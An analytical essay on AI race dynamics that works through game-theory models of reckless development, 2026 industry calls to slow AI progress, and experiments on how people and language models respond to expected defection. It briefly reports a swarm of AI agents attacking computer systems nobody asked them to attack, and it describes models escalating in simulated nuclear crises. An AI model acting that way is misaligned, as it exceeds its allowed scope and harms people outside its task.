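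| | The rival is careful | The rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | −5p |
| Reckless | 5 − 10p | 1 − 6p |

Against a careful rival, recklessness is the better choice only while 5 − 10p is more than 3, which means p is below 20%. Against a reckless rival, it is the better choice at any p below 1, because the careful side would suffer the rival's catastrophe anyway. At 20%, therefore, greed no longer gives either side a reason to be reckless but fear still does, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game.

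If a catastrophe is worth −D instead of −5, the crossover value of p is 2/(5 + D).

| Value of a catastrophe to each side | Crossover probability |
|---|---|
| 0 (no worse than losing the race) | 40% |
| −5 | 20% |
| −15 | 10% |
| −95 | 2% |

This formula does not include the payoff for losing to a rival that avoids catastrophe. People who favour racing often stress how terrible it would be if the other side won. That prospect is a reason for fear and means that cooperation needs more trust, but it cannot turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

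Being careful can still require a lot of trust in the rival. Just past the crossover, at p = 21%, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will be careful too. This threshold falls to 41% at p = 30% and 14% at p = 50%.

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections could sustain mutual restraint even if they were far from perfect. With their illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for building alone, 1 for a race and 0 for being left behind, each side should hold back if it is at least 11% sure that the other will too. But in another example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. This is also an assurance game, since the United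 States would hold back if it were sure that China would too, but it would have to be at least 90% sure.

The two sides may also disagree about p, and one low estimate is enough to start a race. Suppose one developer puts p at 5% and the other at 30%. The first sees a prisoner's dilemma and cuts corners whatever it expects the other to do. The second would rather be careful, but if it knows what the first believes, it will cut corners too.

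The matrix also assumes that only the winner's project can cause the catastrophe. If each reckless project instead carries an independent risk p of causing it, joining a race makes the race more dangerous. With these payoffs, caution is then the better response to a reckless rival once p exceeds about 17%, and to a careful rival once p exceeds 20%. The game is chicken between those values, and above 20% caution is better whatever the rival does. A developer that expects its rival to cut corners therefore has reason to do the same only if its own haste adds little to the total danger.

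### Small shortcuts

Developers usually choose a degree of care rather than all or none. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams that each choose a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, capability matters more than skimping on safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind which team succeeds, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

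Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all are equally careful. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and those wins are now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at

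s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The formulas for all three of the model's information conditions give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
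| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Here a disaster harms the winner as much as anyone else, which the assurance reading requires, yet the teams give up some safety in most of these cases. Each small cut in safety adds a little risk and a little speed, so full safety is often not an equilibrium even though every team would prefer it. Real developers could be in an assurance game over gross recklessness and a prisoner's dilemma over minor shortcuts.

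Information about capabilities does harm because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks. Inspectors who check safety practices can support an agreement, but if they also reveal how close the rivals are, they may speed up the race.

### How soon the race will end

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does well. A race has many steps, with a small benefit at each and a large prize for finishing first. Unsafe developers save the cost of precautions and move s times as fast as safe ones, but with probability r they have a disaster and get nothing. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others play tit for tat.

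In a short race, only the prize matters. Payoffs are measured as the prize per round, so finishing sooner is worth more. Two safe developers get 1/2 each. An unsafe developer gets s(1 − r) against a safe one and half as much against another unsafe one, where s is its speed relative to a safe developer and r is the probability that it loses its payoff. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe one. Everyone is better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when r is above 1 − 1/s. But imitation favours safety only when safety is also risk-dominant, which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. In simulations at that speed, 81% of the population was unsafe when r was 75%, and almost none was when r was 90%.

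Han and colleagues treat the range between the thresholds as a single problem, but it contains both of the disputed games. A developer gains by cutting corners against a safe rival only while s(1 − r) is more than 1/2, which means r is below 67%. From 33% to 67%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. From 67% to 78%, they are in an assurance game in which cutting corners is still the better choice for a developer unsure what its rival will do. The percentages are so high because a disaster in this model is no worse for the developer than losing, and they would all be lower if it were worse.

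Developers who copy their opponents make no difference in a short race, because an unsafe rival gains a decisive lead before they can respond. In a long race, they help keep development safe even when unsafe work is hard to detect. Believing the race is nearly over can therefore be dangerous in itself, and Han and colleagues warn that announcing that human-level AI is imminent may lead developers to drop precautions.

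### Paying a rival with knowledge

In a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager ask whether the threat of renewed racing could enforce an agreement. In their model, two states do costly research, and one is ahead. Research may produce a discovery or cause an accident that hurts both. One of the discoveries will be transformative, but nobody knows which. That discovery ends the race, rewards the winner and harms the loser.

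In the agreement that Stafford and Trager study, the lagging state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, both race from then on. If both comply, the leader is sure to finish first, the lagging state gets knowledge without paying for research, and there are fewer accidents.

Whether this works depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one example, both states accept only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is no longer worried enough to share. Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. When the harm to the loser falls from 4 per period to 1, the leader has too little to fear from a race, and the two states don't reach a deal at any gap.

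Sharing knowledge can persuade the laggard to stop its research when paying it would not. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays, until it no longer needs to, and a laggard that foresees this will not stop. This is the commitment problem again, and sharing knowledge avoids it by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race. For some parameter values in the model, the deal holds even when monitoring is too weak to rule out secret research, because such research is expensive and an accident would expose it.

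Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which nuclear powers offered civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. But some studies find that civilian help made recipients more likely to seek weapons. The bargain leaves the leader free to build the transformative system, and in their model that last step carries no special risk of catastrophe. The bargain would therefore work better if the danger came from accidents during development than if it came from the finished system.

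### What the rivals said and did in 2026

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for slower AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits to the pace, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step.

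The replies were friendly and required little of the men who gave them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan.

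Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's commentary on the essay, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China and shut it out of AI governance. It had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies and supported restrictions on selling it advanced chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard holds back because the leader shares technology with it. A leader that asks for restraint while withholding technology gives the laggard much less reason to agree.

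Axios reported that the United States and China agreed later in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both measures could help the two sides correct misreadings of each other, but a state that meant to race could agree to them just as easily.

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law with five principles, including compulsory outside testing and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He also announced steps that Anthropic had taken alone. The company had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to such work and was moving more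 than 100 others. For 14 days after it finishes a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model to improve the next one.

These steps come closer to a costly signal. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. If the usual lead is three months, six weeks is about half of it. The waiting period is a weaker signal, since Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that he presented the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

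An unsafe power might have done the same. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), so investors did not seem to expect a heavy loss. A company that needed the time to secure its systems might have delayed anyway. One that was ahead might also favour rules that bind its rivals. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that the plan would let established companies write the rules and shut others out. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's effort to set an example by staying in the lead also pushes others to race.

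Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first and AI has great benefits. By cooperation he means slowing down together. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence.

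### What would show which game it is

Racing doesn't show which game a developer is playing, because a developer that would rather cooperate also races if it fears that its rivals will. The test is whether it slows down once it is confident that its rivals are being careful.

Anthropic's delay offers a small test of this kind. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are only weak evidence that Google would press on while a rival held back, because Amodei made the delay public only on 30 November, Google had other competitors, and releasing a model is not necessarily reckless. How Google and OpenAI handle their next large training runs will be more informative, now that they know of the delay.

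A better test would be a reciprocal offer, in which one developer promises to wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next if its rivals do the same and evaluators inside each company confirm it. A rival that believes it is in an assurance game should accept if it trusts the evaluators. If a rival refuses even though the inspections would expose no secrets, it probably expects to gain from racing. The same test would work between governments, but it would be harder to carry out inspections without revealing military secrets.

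A developer with a long lead has little to fear from being careful, so if it keeps cutting corners, it is probably doing so for the prize.

Evidence about the danger also matters, because the game depends on what each side believes about p. Incidents and outside tests can show how often precautions fail and how much speed developers gain by skipping them. If a leader who says that winning is everything changed his mind after a serious accident, that would suggest he had thought p was low. If he accepted that a reckless win would probably be a disaster for his own country and still wanted to race against a careful rival, Katzke and Futerman's assumption that governments put survival first would not hold for him.

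## What people and AI models do when they expect defection

The calculations so far show when a player should defect, given what it expects. They don't show whether real players behave that way. Nobody can test this by assigning some governments to trust their rivals and others to fear them, but psychologists and economists have run such tests on students and online workers, usually for a few dollars. Researchers have also begun to test language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text.

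Most of these experiments use a prisoner's dilemma with money payoffs. A player who cared only about its own earnings would defect whatever it expected the other player to do. If expectations change what people do, people must care about something besides their own earnings.

### Knowing the other player's move

The most direct way to change what a player expects is to reveal the other's move. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992), students played a series of single-round games, each against a different person. In a typical dilemma, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 85 and the cooperator 25. Students played each dilemma three times, once knowing that the other player had defected, once knowing that the other had cooperated, and once without knowing the other's move.

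In *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with 72 students, who each played 50 rounds of each version. The table shows how often students defected. The first row uses the rates that Nasu and Maruyama (2026) give in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*.

| | Other known to have defected | Other known to have cooperated | Other's move unknown |
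|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% |
| Xin and colleagues | 80% | 70% | 64% |

Students cooperated only slightly more after learning that the other player had cooperated than after learning that the other player had defected. In the first experiment, the rates were 16% and 3%.

The last column is harder to explain because the rate of defection was lower than the rates for both known cases. A student who would defect in either case should also defect without knowing which one applies, so the rate should lie between the other two. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect. Shafir and Tversky thought it arose because people who face uncertainty do not think through each possibility, and they explained choices in Newcomb's problem the same way.

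Evidential reasoning would produce a similar pattern, because a player's own choice is a clue to the other's move only while that move is unknown. By the earlier formula, an evidential reasoner should cooperate in Shafir and Tversky's typical game if the two players are at least 57% likely to choose alike. With the average payoffs in the 2026 experiment, the threshold is 80%. Not knowing the other's move raised cooperation by 27.5 percentage points in Shafir and Tversky's experiment and 11 in the 2026 experiment, compared with the average of the two conditions in which players knew it. Evidential reasoning predicts a larger rise where the threshold is lower, which fits these results, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

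Nasu and Maruyama argue that the puzzle comes from treating an expectation as a certainty. Most people who aren't told the other's move are unsure of it, and they may behave differently from people who are sure. If half of Shafir and Tversky's students were unsure, that half must have defected 29% to 42% of the time to produce the overall rate of 63%. Nasu and Maruyama prove that their model can reproduce any three defection rates strictly between 0 and 100%. The model therefore shows that the results are consistent with ordinary probability, but no such set of rates could count against it.

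The newer experiment has two weaknesses. The students believed they were meeting a new partner each time, but the partners did not exist. The researchers also excluded 19 of the original 91 students, some because their answers were unusually consistent. People who always make the same choice ignore what they learn about the other player, so excluding them makes the group look more responsive.

Xin and colleagues also used response times to estimate which way each student leaned before deliberating. News of a defection moved that leaning towards defection by 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, among the two thirds of students with a middling concern for others. Among the most selfish and the most generous students, the shift was 0.06 or less. This may be because someone with a very low or very high overlap weight α should make the same choice whatever the other does, so expectations matter most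 to people in between. But each of the two extreme groups had only 12 members.

Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect again when players stated their own beliefs about the other's move instead of receiving information about it, even in a game that was not a dilemma. If stating an expectation can change a choice, researchers who ask about expectations may be altering the behaviour they want to explain. The effect may be less general than it once seemed. FORRT's *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, records a mixed result for Tversky and Shafir's companion study of gambling. People would again pay to learn an outcome before deciding, but the main finding about taking a second gamble did not replicate.

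### Whether people defect from greed or fear

Expecting defection should matter most to people who defect out of fear. In *Risk and Temptation*, Mengel (2018) compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies, which had more than 3,500 participants in total. An index of fear best explained the differences in cooperation between single-round games, while an index of greed best explained them in repeated games with a fixed number of rounds.

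In a post for the LSE Business Review, Mengel concluded that people usually fail to cooperate because they worry about being exploited, not because they are greedy. One of her examples is the television show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split a jackpot or steal it. A contestant whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so choosing to split loses nothing in that case, while stealing from an opponent who splits gains an extra half of the jackpot. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often. They also talked to each other first, in front of an audience, which students in laboratory experiments seldom do.

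Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, dispute Mengel's result, which rests on 73 games, some of which are not strict prisoner's dilemmas. Across all 73, cooperation was 2.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 rise in the fear index. When Gächter and colleagues kept only the 36 games in which T > R > P > S and mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff, the difference was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, although a sample of 36 games could easily miss a moderate effect.

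They also ran three experiments of their own, with 1,993 participants. In the first, 62 people played 15 games each. In the second, 322 students and online workers started a set of eight games, and in the third, 1,609 online workers each played one of those eight. The fear index had no detectable effect in any of the experiments. Greed clearly reduced cooperation only in the second, where the same people saw several games and could compare them. Only the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection affected cooperation in all three experiments.

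This is weaker evidence against fear than it appears, because of how the payoffs vary across the eight games. Gächter and colleagues measure fear as a share of P and greed as a share of T. In currency units, raising the fear index lowered S by 70 or 140, while raising the greed index increased T by 200. To reduce the gain from mutual cooperation, they raised P from 200 to 400, which also doubled P − S. Some of the effect they attribute to the gain from cooperation could therefore be due to fear.

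A single number that combines all four payoffs predicts cooperation fairly well. The K-index is the gain from mutual cooperation divided by the whole range of payoffs:

K = (R − P) / (T − S).

K equals 0.4 in the greed-led example and 0.25 in the fear-led one. Among the students in the second experiment, cooperation fell from 49% in the game with the highest K to 28% in the game with the lowest, and the rank correlation between K and cooperation was 0.90. Among online workers the correlation was about 0.6, which could be due to chance because there were only eight games.

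Two earlier thresholds depend on K. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect should cooperate if its overlap weight α is at least (1 − K)/(1 + K). An evidential reasoner should cooperate if the two players are at least 1/(1 + K) likely to choose alike. Both thresholds fall as K rises, so goodwill and evidential reasoning predict the same ranking of games by cooperation rate, and cooperation rates alone cannot show which of the two motivates people.

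### Do expectations cause the choice?

In the two larger experiments, Gächter and colleagues asked players how likely the other player was to choose each option. Players who expected more cooperation cooperated more, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.48. Someone who was 10 points more confident that the other would cooperate was 4 to 6 points more likely to cooperate. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) also found that expectations closely tracked actual cooperation as the reward for cooperating rose.

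Pletzer et al. (2018) combined many studies and found that people with more concern for others also expect more cooperation from them, which partly explains why they cooperate more. They also found that even selfish people cooperate more when they expect cooperation in return. Balliet and Van Lange, in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, analyzed 212 estimates of the link between trust and cooperation and found that the link is stronger when interests conflict more.

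None of this proves that expecting defection makes people defect. Deciding to defect may instead lead people to expect defection from others, either because they assume others will do the same or because they want an excuse. That assumption is not always a mistake, since a player who knows nothing about a partner has some reason to treat its own inclination as a clue to what people do.

Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, proposed that cooperative people think others vary in how cooperative they are, whereas competitive people think everyone is competitive. Experience alone could produce this difference. Suppose half of all partners play tit for tat and half always defect. A player who always cooperates sees half of its partners cooperate and half defect, so it learns that people differ. A player who always defects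 causes the tit-for-tat partners to defect after their first move, so nearly everyone looks competitive to it.

How widely this pattern holds is uncertain. *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict* (Schlenker and Goldman, 1978) reports that critics had seriously questioned how general it was and that some data seemed to contradict its basic predictions.

People who expect cooperation cooperate more, but a good part of this correlation seems to come from people assuming that others share their intentions. If the correlations in Gächter and colleagues' data were entirely causal, a player who went from expecting certain defection to expecting certain cooperation would become 43 to 58 percentage points more likely to cooperate. When experimenters revealed the other player's move, the cooperation rate was 13 points higher after cooperation than after defection in Shafir and Tversky's experiment,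 and 10 points higher in the later one. The comparison is rough, since the games and the people differed, and knowing a move may affect people differently from guessing it.

### Experiments that change expectations

Better evidence comes from studies in which the researcher controls what people expect. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2004) did this with students at the University of Zurich, who decide each semester whether to give to two funds for fellow students. They told some that 64% of students had contributed in the past and others that 46% had. Both figures were true but came from different periods. Students who saw the higher figure gave slightly more often, by about two percentage points. The effect was small partly because most students had given before and had settled habits.

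Another method is to ask each person what they would do for every possible choice by others, and then hold them to the answer that applies. Differences between one person's answers can't come from projecting their own intentions onto others. Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter (2010) used this method in a game in which groups of four contribute to a common fund. About half the participants contributed more when others did, and about a quarter contributed nothing regardless of what others did. The first group resembles safe powers, which defect only if they expect others to, while the second would still contribute nothing if they expected others to cooperate.

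Shared experience can also raise trust. *Cooperation in PD Games* (2001) describes an experiment in which people first played games where both sides did best by coordinating. Those who had succeeded in coordinating were more likely to cooperate in a later prisoner's dilemma, and the effect was strongest when they had kept the same partner in the earlier games. This supports starting rivals on easy joint tasks. However, the experimenters could not choose which pairs succeeded, and those pairs may have been more cooperative to begin with.

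Gächter and colleagues accidentally found another influence on expectations. They labelled the two moves A and B at random, so that A meant cooperating for some pairs and defecting for others. In the third experiment, most participants expected their partner to choose A, whichever move it stood for. The label explained their stated expectations far better than the payoffs did. Part of this effect may come from the question, which asked how likely the other player was to choose A. Even so, a trivial cue seems able to change what people expect when they play once with a stranger.

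### Repeated dilemmas

In theory, players who meet repeatedly should start by cooperating if they believe the chance of meeting a reciprocator is high enough. The formula derived earlier for permanent retaliation gives the minimum chance, which falls as the future becomes more important. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette tested this with 266 New York University students in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). They set T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R and the chance of another round, which serves as the discount factor δ.

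| Chance of another round (δ) | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never worthwhile | 72% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 81% | 27% | 16% |

Students cooperated in about a tenth of their choices in the top left cell and about three quarters in the bottom right. When R was 32 and δ was 0.75, two patient players could have sustained cooperation, but the threshold was 81% and cooperation stayed low. As the students gained experience, cooperation grew only where the threshold was well below one half.

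Dal Bó and Fréchette reached a similar conclusion in a 2018 review of many such experiments, with more than 150,000 choices. People rarely cooperate for long where the theory rules it out. Where the theory allows it, cooperation becomes common only when a player can start it without needing much confidence that the other will cooperate too. Even then, the amount of cooperation varies a good deal between groups with the same payoffs.

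These results concern a threshold that researchers calculated from the payoffs, not what the players believed. Masaki Aoyagi, Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel (2024) measured beliefs directly in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* by asking players what they expected the other to do in each round. The expectations were fairly accurate, but players were consistently too pessimistic in the early rounds of games with no fixed end and too optimistic near the end of games with a known last round.

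Early pessimism is the more harmful error here, because the first few moves often decide whether cooperation starts at all. Aoyagi and colleagues also found that the same expectation led to different choices in the two kinds of game, as one would expect if a known last round removes the threat of retaliation. Players' strategies mostly made sense given their beliefs, so changing a player's beliefs may be the way to change their strategy.

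According to Hashidate's summary, Gill and Rosokha (2024) found that in games without a fixed end, players' beliefs about a partner strongly predict cooperation and become more accurate with experience. Rivals who expect defection may leave the game before their beliefs improve.

Even when people know exactly how their partner will respond, few consistently play as the theory recommends. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) told people that the computer they were playing against would retaliate permanently after a single defection, so they didn't have to guess its moves and had no reason to be kind to it. Only 1–3% of them followed the theory perfectly across all their games, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. Some of the defection in repeated games must therefore come from poor calculation, which reassurance about the partner would not remove.

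### Striking first out of fear

In a prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear both lead to defection, so an observer can't tell them apart. In *Preemptive Strike*, Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi (2013) removed greed as a motive. Two players each start with 1,500 yen and a button. If nobody presses, both keep their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, costs the other 1,000 yen and disables the other's button. Pressing never earns anything, so a selfish player who feels safe should not press.

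A player who strikes first is guaranteed 1,400 yen. A player who waits gets 1,500 yen if the other also waits and 500 yen if the other strikes. Someone who cares only about money should therefore strike if the chance of the other striking exceeds 10%, which means the belief threshold for waiting is 90%.

Players pressed the attack button much more often when their partner also had one than when only they could attack. The partner's button was the only difference, so spite cannot explain the extra attacks. This is some of the clearest evidence that expecting defection can cause defection, even between people who have nothing to gain from each other's loss. The game resembles Schelling's story of the householder and the burglar, except that players risked losing yen rather than being shot.

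It would be a mistake to apply the rates from such games to states with nuclear weapons. Participants in Gächter and colleagues' last experiment earned about $3 on average. Gächter and colleagues cite studies of public goods and trust games that found similar behaviour at somewhat higher stakes, but a person could still lose those amounts without much harm.

Multiplying every payoff by a million would not change how confident a player must be of the other's cooperation to justify cooperating. But the risk of destruction raises the confidence needed, as the offensive realists argue. In the button game, if the victim's loss were ten times as large, a 1% chance of attack would be enough to justify striking first, instead of 10%. Striking first would become less attractive if it also exposed the attacker to retaliation or ruin. In the experiment, an attack disables the victim completely, but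 a state with missiles hidden at sea could still retaliate.

Governments also differ from students in ways that could make them more or less likely to defect. They have time to think, advisers who disagree, and long records of each other's conduct. They can also talk, inspect and build defences. But a leader answers for millions of other people and may feel less entitled to risk trusting others than someone playing with the experimenter's money. Laboratory results therefore support causal claims, such as that fear alone can lead people to attack, much better than they support estimates of how often it would.

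### Language models in dilemmas

Language models can play the same games, and they allow a cleaner test than people do. A researcher can start many identical copies with no memory of earlier rounds and vary only what each is told about its partner. Any difference in behaviour must come from that information or from chance.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Elif Akata, Lion Schulz and colleagues tested several models, the most capable of which was GPT-4, released in March 2023. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game after its partner defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. It became more forgiving when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes.

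In another game, the partner alternated between two options, and GPT-4 would have done best by alternating too. It predicted the pattern correctly when asked but kept choosing its own preferred option. It adapted better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Researchers who measure what a model expects therefore cannot assume that it acts on that expectation.

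In *Nicer Than Humans* (2025), Nicoló Fontana, Francesco Pierri and Luca Maria Aiello matched OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with opponents that defected at random over 100 rounds, each at a different fixed rate. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were especially forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. Since two successive models from the same company behaved so differently, no single result describes how language models in general respond to defection.

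In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments like Axelrod's, and varied the chance that each match would end. They report that Google's models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile opponents, and did badly as a result. Anthropic's model was the most forgiving. The models in these three studies are now well behind the best, so the rankings may not apply to their successors.

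Newer models would not remove two other difficulties. The first is that the prisoner's dilemma appears throughout the text models learn from, along with advice on how to play it. A model that recognises the game may be repeating what people have written about it. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) tests models on Shafir and Tversky's three versions of the game and adds a fourth, in which the player can pay to learn the other's move. Because the paper aims to simulate people, its models are meant to reproduce the human pattern, in which players cooperate most when they don't know the other's move. A model could match that pattern because it had read about the original experiment. A match would therefore show how well the model imitates students, but it wouldn't show what the model would do with goals of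 its own.

The second difficulty is that a model's choices can depend on how the game is described. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 the same payoffs in different social settings, such as dealings between friends or between heads of state. GPT-3.5 responded strongly to the setting and showed little understanding of the payoffs, while the other two took account of both. People respond to labels too, as in the case of the options named A and B. Researchers testing a model would therefore do better to use unfamiliar payoffs and several stories, and to check that its choices follow the payoffs before interpreting them as a response to fear.

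Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) comes closest to the case of powers that could destroy each other, and it used much more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash). Pairs of models played the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, each model forecast its rival's next move before announcing an intention and choosing an action, so the study recorded expectations as well as choices. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give way, and no model chose to surrender or make concessions. Conflict came sooner when each side had reason to believe the other's threats.

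That last result fits the theory of first strikes, in which a credible threat gives the other side a reason to act before it is carried out. But Payne did not assign the models' expectations at random, so their forecasts could reflect plans they had already formed, as people's beliefs can. The models also had nothing at stake, and a model asked to play a leader in a nuclear crisis may write the escalation that such stories usually contain.
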